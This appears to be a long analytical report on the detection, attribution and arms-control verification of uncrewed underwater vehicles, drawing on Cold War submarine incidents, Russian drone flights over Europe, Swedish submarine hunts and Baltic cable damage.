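A navy that learns to detect UUVs must decide whether to reveal that it can, much as the United States had to in the 1960s. If the navy has only one method and the sender could defeat that method by changing a propeller, silence is militarily better. But silence doesn't deter anyone, and the sender will continue to underestimate d. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing that a weapon works while hiding how it works. The navy could return a captured UUV without explaining how it found the vehicle, or publish only the date and approximate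 place of a detection. The sender would then know that its vehicles were less safe than it had thought, but not what to change.

Secrecy also affects the judgement of the government that relies on it. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to small groups, so even some senior policymakers know nothing about them. Participants in classified wargames may hear only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Officials negotiating with a rival may therefore not know that their own navy has UUVs outside the rival's submarine base. Holmes adds that crews who can't practise openly with a secret weapon may use it badly when they need it.

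Concealment could encourage risky missions even if the rival never finds a vehicle, because it can also hide a mission from people who might object to it. For example, someone who knows that a summit is planned for next week might want the mission postponed.

### What fleets since 1865 suggest

Statistics on navies offer a broader but indirect test. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, asked whether countries with large navies get into more disputes than similar countries without them. They expected more disputes because ships can move and submarines can hide. In their example, a battleship's guns set in concrete on a coast would threaten only a small area, but nobody nearby would doubt that they would stay there. On a ship, the guns can threaten far more places, but a rival can't know where they will be or whether their owner will risk the ship. Gartzke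 and Lindsay call this a trade-off between "winning" and "warning".

The study used data on fleets from 1865 to 2011. For each pair of countries in each year, it recorded whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, which could range from a threat of force to war. It compared this with each navy's tonnage and its numbers of battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines, while controlling for other differences such as overall national power and the distance between capitals. A statistical method designed for rare events gave similar results.

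Countries with disproportionately large navies started more disputes, even allowing for their military spending, and the effect grew faster as navies became larger. Their disputes also tended to happen further from home. Submarines and battleships were associated with more disputes than their tonnage alone would predict, while aircraft carriers were associated with slightly fewer. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that a carrier can make a visible threat without firing, whereas a submarine loses its main advantage if it shows itself.

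The results for different types of submarine only partly fit this explanation. Diesel-electric attack submarines were associated with more disputes, but missile submarines were not, even though they depend on hiding more than any other vessel in the data. Nuclear propulsion had no statistically significant effect, but few countries have nuclear submarines, so there was little data.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that missile submarines are an exception that supports their rule. Everyone knows that the submarines exist and can retaliate, so hiding them makes the threat of retaliation more certain. This is plausible and fits the distinction between a system's existence and its location. But it also means that stealth by itself doesn't predict disputes. An effect that appears only in diesel attack submarines could come from the sort of country that buys them. Middle powers can afford these submarines,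 and many of those countries have hostile neighbours and disputed waters.

The same problem affects the study as a whole, because a government may build a larger navy when it expects a dispute at sea. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that this wouldn't explain why other countries are also more willing to fight a naval power, although it could if both countries are arming because of the same quarrel. The study controls for many differences between pairs of countries, but it can't measure how much each government expects a war.

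*Strategic Tradeoffs in U.S. Naval Force Structure* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2021) acknowledges that the figures also count ships owned, not missions, so they don't show whether a submarine was near the dispute or in port. Every submarine in the data had a crew, so the results are not direct evidence about UUVs.

In the 2021 article, Gartzke and Lindsay predict that uncrewed ships will make a navy's intentions even harder to read. A rival may not be able to tell whether a government has sent robots because they fight better or because it won't risk its sailors. Their argument is about the missing crew, however, and would apply equally to an easily visible surface drone. A hidden UUV sends no signal until somebody finds it. A navy that wanted to show resolve would probably send something else, as the RAND wargame's finding about crewed forces also suggests.

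### Spying with a crew aboard

Cold War submarine patrols show the risks governments would take on hidden missions even with people aboard. John Murphy, an American officer, organised intelligence teams that included Russian linguists for such patrols from 1962 to 1964. He recalls in *Cold War Warriors Incidents at Sea* that "we were snooping on them and they were snooping on us". The naval history site MaritimeQuest describes a secret American programme called Holystone, in which each patrol lasted about 90 days.

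In November 1969, one of these submarines, USS Gato, collided with the Soviet missile submarine K-19 about 60 metres below the surface of the Barents Sea. Both carried nuclear weapons, according to a history note by EUCOM, the US military's European command. The impact wrecked K-19's bow sonar and bent the covers of its forward torpedo tubes, and its crew had to make an emergency ascent. A Russian account, Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet & American submarines RAMMED one another*, places the Gato inside Soviet territorial waters, testing new radio interception equipment.

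The patrols continued after the Gato collision. Seven months later, USS Tautog was following a Soviet cruise-missile submarine near its Pacific base at Petropavlovsk. The Soviet captain turned sharply to check for pursuers, and his submarine came down on top of the Tautog. According to the Shipyard Blog, both crews returned without casualties.

The Soviet navy took similar risks. In November 1974, the American missile submarine James Madison was leaving Holy Loch, its base in Scotland, when it hit a Soviet submarine that was waiting to follow it. The National Interest's *How a U.S. Navy Nuclear Missile Submarine and Russian Attack Sub Collided* quotes a declassified American report of the collision. This was very close to the incident that writers on UUVs fear most, but neither the collision nor the journalist Jack Anderson's report of it in January 1975 led to a crisis.

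These cases count against the idea that a crew prevents reckless missions. Both governments repeatedly put more than a hundred people in danger, close to a rival's coast, with nuclear weapons aboard. The cases also support Carson, since both sides said little in public after collisions. But apparently nobody died, so the cases can't show whether the silence would have lasted after a sinking. Each navy was also doing the same thing to the other, which made it awkward for either to complain. In the rule, R was small because a side that retaliated would have invited retaliation for its own next patrol.

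It is harder to show that concealment made the patrols possible. The United States also sent crewed aircraft along Soviet borders, where radar could detect them. Some of these "ferret" flights were meant to provoke a reaction so that the Americans could locate Soviet radars and study how air defences worked. A government willing to take those risks with aircraft that radar could detect might have sent submarines even if they had been easier to detect.

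Cold War spy missions give some evidence that concealment encourages risk. Washington stopped flying spy planes over the Soviet interior after Gary Powers's aircraft was lost in 1960, but continued submarine patrols despite several collisions. Moscow could display wreckage and a pilot after the loss of the plane, but had neither after the collisions. The difference may also reflect the available substitutes, since satellites soon took over much of the aircraft's work, while nothing could easily replace a submarine listening outside a port. In 1976 the House Select Committee on Intelligence listed submarines first among the risks of collecting intelligence (*The Unexpurgated Pike Report*, 1992).

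Concealment can also lead forces hunting a hidden vessel to take more risks. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships used small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear-tipped torpedo. The torpedo's near-use remained secret until 1995, when a journalist published an account based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led the submarine's radio intercept team. The National Security Archive notes that Vasily Arkhipov, another officer aboard, later confirmed the details of the encounter in a presentation but avoided discussing nuclear weapons. If the Americans had known about the torpedo, they would have had a strong reason to keep their distance. A coastguard that attacks a UUV without knowing its payload could make a similar mistake, though a UUV has no captain aboard who might be provoked into firing.

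### Drones that people saw but governments could not trace

Unlike the submarines on patrol, the drones over Europe had no crews, many people reported seeing them, and it remained uncertain who had sent them. In *Russia’s UAV Campaign Over Europe*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Edwards, Fox O’Loughlin and Bearn (2026) compiled 144 reported incidents in 13 countries between August 2024 and February 2026. They left out flights they judged to be the work of hobbyists or spillover from the war in Ukraine.

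Germany had 58 of the incidents, Belgium 25 and Denmark 16. About 48% were over military sites, 26% over infrastructure such as ports and power facilities, and 18% over civilian airports. Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours on 22 September 2025, disrupting 190 flights. Reports averaged four a month until August 2025, then 22.5 a month from September to December. That leaves fewer than ten for January and February 2026. The decline could mean the sender stopped, or it could reflect winter weather or fading press interest.

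Edwards and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that Russia conducted a drone campaign and likely that ships linked to Russia launched some of the aircraft. They compared reported drone sightings with ship-tracking data and interviewed European officials. They don't claim that every sighting was of a Russian drone, or of a drone at all. No European government had publicly blamed Russia for a coordinated campaign. The firmest case they cite came in February 2026, when Sweden jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. The Swedish military assessed that the drone had come from a Russian spy ship.

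Other investigators doubt that many of the drones existed. The Dutch outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings in 11 countries from autumn 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Denmark's military evaluated its own forces' reports in June 2026 and found that they ranged from probable airliners to confirmed drones. Edwards and colleagues reply that poor sensors would leave many real flights unconfirmed, and that confusion suits Russia anyway. The first point is fair, but the second makes the theory hard to disprove, because both confirmed and unconfirmed sightings would then support it.

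Some cases are stronger. In January 2025, Danish police confirmed that up to 20 large drones had flown in formation over the port of Køge, which NATO uses to move forces towards the Baltic states. The drones disappeared over the sea. The i Paper's *Putin is flying spy drones over critical UK sites* (2026) reports a separate count of 56 incidents in 18 months involving drones that ships might have launched, compared with 31 in the previous three years. The newspaper calls this an 80% increase, but the monthly rate more than tripled.

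If Russia was responsible, the flights illustrate the second row of the first table, in which a rival detects the vehicle but can't prove who sent it. Edwards and colleagues divide attribution into three questions: whether the drone is Russian-made, who launched it and from where, and whether the Kremlin is directing a campaign. An investigator with a 70% chance of answering each question, independently of the others, would answer all three only 34% of the time. In RNZ's *The Kremlin’s brazen tactics*, Jacob Kaarsbo, a former Danish intelligence official, describes a similar problem with armed guards on Russian-linked tankers. He says "everyone with even half a clue" knows that the guards answer to Moscow, but that it is hard to prove.

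The flights carried little risk for the sender, partly because they were hard to attribute and partly because the sender seldom lost a drone. European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026) reports that nobody shot down or intercepted any of the drones seen over air bases and airports, so L was also close to zero. European governments hesitated to shoot them down because of legal restrictions, the danger of firing near airports and the cost of missiles.

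The operators may even have partly wanted the drones to be seen. Edwards and colleagues compare the flights to a Russian military practice called "reconnaissance by battle", in which an attack forces defenders to reveal their positions. Detection has drawbacks, but a drone that makes a base switch on its radar or scramble its jets collects intelligence that a hidden one could not.

A comparison with Poland shows why attribution alone may not deter. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, up to 24 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO knew whose they were and sent up fighters, but it didn't retaliate against Russia. Some of the drones may have strayed from the war in Ukraine, which gave governments a reason for caution. Still, if R is only 2 in the original example, the sender loses 7 when detection and attribution are certain, so a mission worth 10 goes ahead. Baker expects such grey-zone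 activity to continue as long as the sender can absorb the consequences and has something to gain.

People also reported drones over nuclear sites, including Kleine-Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, which reportedly store American nuclear bombs, and Île Longue, where France bases its missile submarines. None of the three countries treated the flights as preparation for a disarming strike. That gives some reason to hope that a country would also react calmly to a UUV outside a submarine base. But a UUV might be able to follow a submarine out to sea, which a small drone over a pier can't do. If France found a listening device in the channel outside Île Longue, it would have more reason to worry about the submarines it already had on patrol.

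An underwater vehicle caught in a net would also be harder to deny than the drones over Copenhagen. Those drones, if they were drones, flew away and left investigators with witness statements. A captured vehicle has components, software and stored data, even if its owner has removed the markings. Detection may be much less likely underwater than over a European airport, but attribution after a capture is probably more likely. With a 0.05 chance of detection, however, raising the chance of attribution from one half to certainty increases the expected cost of the original mission from 0.75 to only 1.25, so a navy that trusts its stealth has little reason to worry about leaving evidence.

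## How uncrewed deployments can be detected without cooperation

A captured vehicle can reveal a great deal about its owner, but most are never captured. To learn about a rival's UUVs, a state therefore has to look for evidence at every stage of a vehicle's life, from the factory to the patrol area. It can use only its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which arms control specialists call national technical means. None of these tools reveals all five facts that make up observability.

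| Method | Existence and numbers | Location | Owner | Payload | Orders and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Vehicles left in the open, docks, support ships | In port or on the surface | Usually clear in port | Hull size sets a limit | Nothing |
| Seabed microphones | Some of the vehicles that pass | Near the array | Only if the sound matches a known type | Nothing | Route gives a hint |
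| Active sonar | Vehicles within range | Distance and direction | Nothing | Rough size of the vehicle | Reaction to the pulse gives a hint |
| Radar on aircraft and surface vessels | Vehicles with a mast up | While the mast is up | Shape of the mast may help | Little | Nothing |
| Radio interception | Vehicles that transmit | While transmitting | Type of signal may help | Nothing | Shows how often the vehicle reports |
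| Recovered hardware | One vehicle | Where somebody found it | Often clear from parts and labels | Clear for that vehicle | Partly clear, if the data is readable |

### Factories and ports

Contracts and factory announcements give a rough idea of numbers. Australia's A$1.7 billion for the Ghost Shark would buy 56 vehicles at A$30 million each or 28 at A$60 million, and fewer if some of the money pays for maintenance. Factory capacity is an even rougher guide. Binnie notes in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* that a factory Anduril announced in 2024 would raise production of its smaller Dive-LD from 12 a year to 200, but that it is unclear how many the company has delivered. Over two years, those rates would produce between 24 and 400 vehicles.

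China publishes less, so outsiders depend more on pictures, some of which surface by chance. Naval News' *Candid Image Gives First Evidence Of China’s Secretive Armed Underwater Drone* analyses a photograph of a large covered object on a truck in a Chinese city. The object's outline suggests a large UUV. According to the article, it is likely to be armed, but no weapons are visible in the photograph.

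Satellite imagery is a more systematic way to detect deployments, but someone still has to look at the right picture. Naval News' *China's Secret Extra-Large Submarine Drone Program Revealed* (2022) identified two large UUVs on a quay at the Sanya naval base on Hainan. They had been there since March or April 2021, about a year and a half before the article, and anyone could view the images on Google Earth. Intelligence agencies may have noticed them sooner.

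Satellites can photograph submarines at the pier, but even very large UUVs are easier to hide. China keeps its two 40-metre craft in floating docks, according to Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized ‘XXL’ Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea*. A dock can carry its vehicle out to sea and release it away from other ships. Satellite pictures have still shown the vehicles' length, the shape of their rudders and the absence of a sail, the tower on top of most submarines.

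They did not show at first that the vehicles were uncrewed. Naval News initially called one of them a submarine, and became confident that it had no crew only after seeing how China housed and deployed it. A vessel's shape alone is a poor guide to whether it has a crew. In June 2026 a satellite photographed another large Chinese submarine without a sail. TWZ's *New Large Chinese Submarine With Very Unique Feature* (2026) points out that a Chinese shipbuilder had proposed an uncrewed craft with a broadly similar hull, but also that the shipyard had launched a smaller submarine without a sail eight years earlier.

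### Launch

A rival tracking a mother ship by satellite can still miss the moment it releases a vehicle. The two ships that China seems to have built for this purpose are recognisable, but civilian ships can do the same job. An inquiry for the Swedish Government (2001) judged it relatively easy to convert an ordinary ship to carry a miniature submarine inside its hull and launch it unseen. The Soviet research ship Akademik Aleksey Krylov, which first sailed in 1982, could launch one through a large hatch in its side. The inquiry added that the Soviet Union could have moved small submarines between seas by river, or taken them apart and sent them by rail.

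A vehicle's endurance only loosely limits where it could have started. A Dive-LD can stay at sea for about ten days and, at 5 km/h, could end up 1,200 km from its launch point, so finding one in the Strait of Hormuz would not show which port or ship had launched it.

### A line of sensors across a strait

Once a vehicle is under way, a strait is the most practical place to look for it. Navies can lay microphones on the seabed and connect them to shore by cable, which gives them power and a fast link. If the strait is w km wide and each sensor detects a UUV within r km on either side, one line needs at least

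n = w / 2r

sensors. For a strait 250 km wide, about the width of the Miyako Strait, this gives:

| Detection range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 25 |
| 2 km | 63 |
| 500 m | 250 |

The ranges are illustrative. The shorter ones are probably more realistic, at least for passive sonar, because a slow battery-powered vehicle has no diesel engine or reactor pumps to hear.

The formula also spaces the sensors as widely as possible, so coverage is weak between them. With a 2 km range, a UUV travelling at 10 km/h directly over a sensor stays within range for 24 minutes. If it passes 1.9 km to one side, close to the midpoint between two sensors, it stays within range for less than eight minutes. Placing the sensors 3 km apart instead of 4 km would guarantee about 16 minutes within range but would require 84 sensors.

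Sensors also break down. If each of the 63 sensors has a 5% chance of being out of order, the line has a 96% chance of having at least one gap. This matters little against a rival that doesn't know where the gaps are, since a vehicle crossing at a random point would meet one only 5% of the time. But a rival that has damaged a sensor itself can send every vehicle through the same gap. In *Uncrewed and Undersea*, Sullivan (2026) expects China to use its large UUVs partly to degrade America's undersea surveillance system, so the vehicles might be able to make such gaps themselves.

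Noise can open much larger gaps. If a storm raises background noise tenfold, and sound weakens with the square of the distance, the 2 km range falls to about 630 metres and the 63 sensors cover only 32% of the strait. An operator could hold a UUV nearby until the weather turned bad.

The false alarm rate determines whether anybody acts on a detection. If each sensor raises one false alarm a week, the line produces about 3,300 a year. If 12 UUVs cross in a year and the line detects 90% of them, about one alarm in 300 is real. Sending a patrol boat to every alarm would mean about nine trips a day.

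A second line of sensors 10 km behind the first would let analysts ignore any alarm that has no match, because a UUV that crosses the first line at 10 km/h should reach the second about an hour later. If they accepted a match from any of the five nearest sensors within a two-hour window, false alarms would produce about 195 matching pairs a year. The system would detect about ten UUVs instead of eleven, but one warning in 21 would be real. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a whale that swam across both lines would also produce a match.

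### Looking for a vehicle on patrol

Beyond the strait, the searcher no longer knows which line the vehicle has to cross, and the search problem resembles the one for missile submarines. A UUV is slower than a submarine but also smaller, and therefore harder to detect by several methods. If it reflects a hundredth as much active sonar energy as a submarine, a sonar that detects the submarine at 5 km would detect the UUV at only about 1.6 km, because an echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance.

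Magnetic detectors also have trouble finding small vessels. Excalibur weighs 19 tonnes, about a thousandth as much as one of America's current missile submarines. If it contained a thousandth as much steel, a detector would have a tenth of the range against it. One manufacturer claims a range of 1,200 metres for an airborne detector. That would fall to 120 metres, not much more than the height at which an aircraft carries it.

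Patrol aircraft can drop buoys that listen for underwater sound, and can use radar to detect a raised mast. They can search a large area but cannot stay long. Uncrewed surface vessels can stay for months, but they are easy to see and seize. In August 2022, Iran's Revolutionary Guards tried to take a Saildrone, a small American uncrewed surface vessel, in the Persian Gulf. Days later, Iran briefly seized two more in the Red Sea.

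A UUV is easiest to find when it surfaces, but it may surface rarely. If a vehicle comes up for ten minutes every ten days, a single satellite picture has a 1 in 1,440 chance of being taken while it is on the surface. Taking one picture a day for a year would give about a 22% chance of catching it at least once, even if skies were always clear and analysts could always recognise a small mast among the waves.

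Radio receivers can listen continuously, which makes them better suited to detecting vehicles that appear only briefly. A receiver 25 metres up a ship's mast can pick up a signal from an antenna 2 metres above the water at about 26 km, and an aircraft flying at 8,000 metres can pick it up at about 370 km. Measurements from two receivers in different places give an estimate of where the signal came from. Encryption hides the message, but the type of signal may suggest who built the radio. A vehicle can make interception harder by sending short, weak bursts or aiming a narrow beam at a satellite.

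### Vehicles that fishermen find

Many publicly known UUV discoveries come from breakdowns and fishermen rather than from sensors. On 30 December 2024, fishermen found a yellow vehicle marked "HY-119" off Masbate, in the central Philippines. A navy spokesman said it no longer worked, according to The Star's *Suspected Chinese drone ‘non-operational’ when recovered* (2025). It was 3.5 metres long and weighed 94 kg. The regional police director initially gave its length as about six feet (1.8 metres) and told AFP that an internet search had linked its marking to a Chinese navigation and communication system, CBS News reported.

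TWZ's *Chinese Underwater Sea Glider Drone Caught By Fisherman In The Philippines* says that the captured glider looked almost identical to vehicles that Indonesian fishermen had recovered at least three times in 2019 and 2020. All of them resembled the Sea Wing, a glider from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A glider makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. It can work for up to a month and needs no propeller, so it makes very little noise for a seabed array to detect. But it surfaces often, and a broken one may float for a long time.

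Such finds are weak evidence of how many vehicles a state has deployed. Three finds suggest about 30 gliders if fishermen recover one in ten, but about 3,000 if they recover one in a thousand. Fishermen are also more likely to recover vehicles that float in busy fishing grounds, and will probably never find a heavy craft that sinks in deep water.

Recovering a device does not always reveal who operated it. In September 2025, fishermen off Palawan, in the western Philippines, found a device with a sensor for measuring salinity, temperature and depth. GMA News (2025) reported that the sensor had a serial number and Chinese labelling, but that the coast guard still wanted a forensic examination to establish where the device came from. A label on a part identifies its maker, but the device's operator could be a navy, a university or a foreign customer.

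### A captured American vehicle

In a better-documented case, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures on 8 September 2026 of a Dive-LD, a US submarine drone, that they said they had captured that day in the Strait of Hormuz during Iran's conflict with the United States. The Guards said they had "trapped" it, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says it captured US submarine drone* (2026). The Pentagon said it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier.

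According to Anduril, this vehicle had already operated in the region for thousands of hours over several months. Iran had good reason to look for it but captured it only after it broke down, which suggests that Iranian sensors were not reliably detecting such vehicles. However, two days before the capture, Iran claimed to have attacked an American uncrewed submarine trying to enter the strait. Iran did not connect the two events, so outsiders can't tell whether it had ever detected a working vehicle.

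The drone was easy to attribute because most of the name "Dive-LD" was still legible on the hull and American officials acknowledged losing an underwater drone. Because nobody destroyed it, TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* infers that American forces had lost track of it completely. If so, this supports the concern that an owner may know very little about where its vehicle is in a crisis.

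The vehicle's mission is less clear. The Pentagon said it was "surveying regional waters". Such a survey could help clear mines or find a safe route for tankers, but a similar vehicle could monitor Iranian ports. The Pentagon added that the vehicle had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar. Iran can check these claims to some extent, but everyone else has to rely on the accounts of two governments with strong reasons to exaggerate.

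### Why payload and autonomy stay hidden

A photograph of a UUV usually shows only its exterior. Analysts can calculate what might fit inside, but not what its owner has loaded. Naval News reasons that a crewed submarine as long as China's 40-metre craft typically has room for eight heavyweight torpedoes, and that an uncrewed one might carry more. This is a sensible estimate of capacity, but the same space could equally be filled with batteries and microphones.

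Even reliable information about what a vehicle is carrying goes out of date quickly. Anduril advertises the Dive-LD for seabed mapping, intelligence gathering, mine warfare and placing objects underwater. A rival that confirmed one vehicle was carrying cameras would not know what it was carrying a few days later, or what the vehicle next to it was carrying.

Autonomy is even harder to observe because it depends mainly on software. An antenna shows that a vehicle can receive orders, but not what it may do without them. Behaviour is ambiguous too. If a seabed array records a UUV turning towards a missile submarine, the UUV's software may have turned it to follow the submarine, an operator may have ordered the turn through a relay, or the vehicle may have reached the next point on a planned route. Engineers who recover a vehicle may be able to read its instructions if the memory isn't encrypted,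 but the owner can then load different instructions into the rest of the fleet.

### Sweden's submarine hunts

Sweden has more public experience than almost any other country of searching for small, unidentified vessels near its coast. It had good reason to suspect Soviet submarines after one ran aground in October 1981 about 10 km from the naval base at Karlskrona. A year later, the Swedish navy spent weeks hunting suspected submarines in Hårsfjärden, a bay near Stockholm with another naval base. According to the Naval Submarine League, the navy used 47 depth charges and five mines but did not force any submarines to the surface. In 1983, a government commission concluded that six submarines had been involved, three of them miniature, and blamed the Soviet Union. Sweden protested to Moscow.

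One of the best-known pieces of evidence was a 3-minute 47-second recording of a propeller, made on 12 October 1982. For 25 years, analysts judged that it came from a submarine. In 1993 they towed a loudspeaker through the same waters to test whether an unusual pattern in the sound came from an underwater source beneath a moving surface. The results seemed to support this theory, but the analysts had assumed that no boat was nearby when the recording was made, and nobody had a reliable record of that day's surface traffic.

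A taxi boat called the Amalia had been in the area. Its skipper listened to the recording and thought it sounded very much like his boat, which had a notch in one propeller blade. Sangfelt and Sundin recorded the Amalia and compared its sound with the 1982 recording in a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, *Resultat av Analysuppdrag HKV 23 321:61522, MTRL ref 252:3301* (2008). In one of the new recordings, the propeller turned 3.23 times a second, the same rate as in 1982. They concluded that the boat was the likely source, although they could not reproduce the unusual pattern. They also examined a sonar ping from the day before, which could have come from a Swedish helicopter or a foreign sonar. Carl Bildt, then foreign minister, who had served on the 1983 commission, replied that the Amalia finding should be weighed with a "very long list of other indications", according to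 The Local's *Bildt* (2008).

In 1992 the navy introduced more sensitive listening buoys, which led to a new kind of mistake. The buoys picked up a rhythmic crackling that analysts attributed to a propeller. According to Brändström (2000), *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten*, the navy recorded the sound 12 times in 1992 and 1993 and classified every case as a submarine, the highest of six grades. In January 1993, Russian and Swedish experts agreed that one recording must have come from an underwater craft if there were no ships on the surface.

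Doubts grew in spring 1994, when about 30 reports arrived from one small area during an exercise. Researchers first suspected swimming deer. On 28 July, the crew of a buoy boat heard the crackling and saw a small animal near the buoy. The military then recorded a mink swimming in a diving tank, and the sound matched. Four weeks before the sighting, Sweden had delivered a letter from Bildt, by then prime minister, to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. In it, Bildt complained about continuing intrusions and suggested that remnants of the Soviet system might be responsible.

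The 12 detections had seemed to support one another, but they all relied on the same mistaken idea about one sound. A sensor network meant to detect UUVs could fail the same way, especially if its designers have few recordings of foreign UUVs to compare with those of small boats and animals.

Some of the intrusions may still have been real despite these mistakes. A second commission, in 1995, considered some of them real. According to The Independent, it cited active sonar contacts from 1988 and 1992 and damage to equipment in a minefield. It also cited a passive sonar contact from October 1982, apparently the recording later traced to the Amalia. But it did not think the evidence justified blaming Russia for any intrusion except that of the grounded submarine.

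The dispute over who owned the submarines continued. Ola Tunander, a researcher who has argued that Western submarines were behind some of the intrusions, describes an official study that found the Soviet Union and its allies had the strongest military reasons to operate in Swedish waters. This is weak evidence of ownership because other countries also had reasons. In 2000 Caspar Weinberger, a former American defence secretary, said on Swedish television that NATO had regularly tested Sweden's defences by agreement. The Swedish Government inquiry found his remarks too general to rely on, and the United States and Britain denied entering Swedish waters without permission.

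### Damaged cables in the Baltic

Investigators have been much better at finding the vessels responsible for recent cable and pipeline damage in the Baltic. In October 2023, an anchor tore open a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. Finnish investigators recovered the anchor and linked it to the Newnew Polar Bear, a Hong Kong-flagged container ship. On 25 December 2024, the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across a power cable and several data cables, and Finnish forces boarded it within hours.

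Most large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. Investigators can use those broadcasts to check which of these ships were near a cable when it failed. They can locate a break in a fibre-optic cable by sending a pulse of light along it and timing the reflection. A delay of one thousandth of a second means the break is about 100 km away. A dragged anchor also leaves a long mark on the seabed.

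Establishing intent was much harder. China blamed a storm for the pipeline damage. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against three officers of the Eagle S in October 2025, ruling that Finland lacked jurisdiction. Sweden seized another ship, the Vezhen, over a broken cable in January 2025, but prosecutors concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage.

A UUV that cut a cable would leave investigators less evidence than a ship would. They would know when and where the break happened, but the vehicle would have no transponder and need not leave a long trail. If no ship had been nearby, they might suspect an underwater vehicle, but they would still have to rule out a cable fault or a fishing boat with its transponder off. Even a clean cut would not show which country had made it.

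### Why states keep detections secret

The Swedish Government inquiry explains why the military reveals so little of what it knows about Soviet miniature submarines. Disclosure could let a foreign power work out how Sweden got the information and predict Swedish countermeasures. The military also worried that knowing what the submarines looked like might influence how people reported something in the water.

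Announcing a single detection can reveal a sensor's location. The sender knows its vehicle's route, so if a rival announces that it heard the vehicle at 3 a.m., the sender can work out where the vehicle was then. If the sender thinks such sensors have a range of 2 km, it can search for one within about 2 km of that point. A vaguer announcement avoids this but is harder for others to check.

Sweden faced that trade-off in 2014. After a week-long search near Stockholm, the military said it had "unambiguous" evidence of a foreign submarine but could not determine its nationality. The military described a "decisive observation" by its sensors but withheld the details for security reasons, according to International Business Times' *Sweden says it has Evidence of 'Serious and Unacceptable' Foreign Submarine Intrusion*.

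Some of the public evidence was later discredited. A photograph from 31 October seemed to show a submarine. The Swedish Armed Forces' *We are absolutely sure of our conclusion* (2015) explains how analysts used lighthouses and other fixed points to place the object within an area 700 metres long and 100 metres wide. Transponder records put a civilian work boat there at the time. A widely discussed sound recording turned out to have a Swedish source. The defence blogger Corporal Frisk (2016) objects that the recording was not among the 21 pieces of evidence that the military considered particularly interesting, so losing it did not undermine the military's conclusion. That is a fair point, but people who could not examine the remaining evidence had to rely on the military's assessment of it.

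### The same sensors and missile submarines

A network that searches for UUVs can also threaten a rival's second-strike capability. In the active sonar example, equipment powerful enough to detect a UUV at 1.6 km could detect a submarine at 5 km. Nobody can build such a sonar to detect UUVs but not submarines, although its owner could promise to delete its recordings of submarines.

The effect of underwater microphones on stability depends on where they are. Chinese microphones near China's own bases would favour the defender, as Stefanick expects. American microphones in the Miyako Strait could warn Japan about Chinese UUVs, but they would also record any Chinese missile submarine heading for the Pacific. China would have a reason to disable the network in a crisis, even if the United States had built it only to detect UUVs. If it did, American commanders would lose their warning system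 when they most wanted it, and might take the damage as a sign of an imminent attack.

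## Could limits on uncrewed vessels be verified?

A state that relies on its own satellites, microphones and lucky finds learns little about what a rival's UUVs carry and almost nothing about what their software permits. An arms control agreement could fill some of these gaps if each side listed its vehicles, let inspectors examine them, or kept records that the other side could check. Verification means establishing whether a state is keeping such an agreement. It is much easier for some limits than for others:

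| Limit | Example of a violation | Best evidence | How easily a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Keeping 70 vehicles under a limit of 50 | Lists, serial numbers, visits to factories and bases | Easily, if the extra vehicles fit in shipping containers |
| Size or range | A 40-metre craft under a 15-metre limit, or extra batteries | Satellite pictures and tape measures for size; battery checks for range | Size with difficulty, range fairly easily |
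| Nuclear payload | A warhead in the payload bay | A radiation detector a few metres away | Easily at sea, less easily in port |
| Operating area | A vehicle inside a closed area around a submarine base | Detection or capture inside the area | Easily for one vehicle, with difficulty for dozens |
| Autonomy | Software that can fire a torpedo without an order | Software, trials and logs | Very easily, because the owner can change the software after an inspection |

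### What inspectors checked under the nuclear treaties

Counting rules let governments limit weapons that they cannot fully see. Under SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever was inside. A similar rule could count every uncrewed underwater vehicle as armed if its type had ever fired a torpedo. Nobody would need to look inside the hulls, but vehicles of that type that carried only cameras would also count toward their owner's limit.

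The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and relied on inspectors. One banned Soviet missile looked the same from the outside as a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

To verify New START, in force from 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a serial number for each missile and bomber. They updated this data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a submarine base, inspectors could choose a missile on a submarine in port and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

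In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems, including those for the INF Treaty and New START. But that record would not include violations that nobody detected. Inspections also weren't the only way to detect violations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, but INF inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence must have found the missile without them.

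### What lapsed with New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side. The right to inspect, the data exchanges and the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites ended too. The two sides also lost the joint commission where either government could raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm", for which Poseidon was an obvious candidate.

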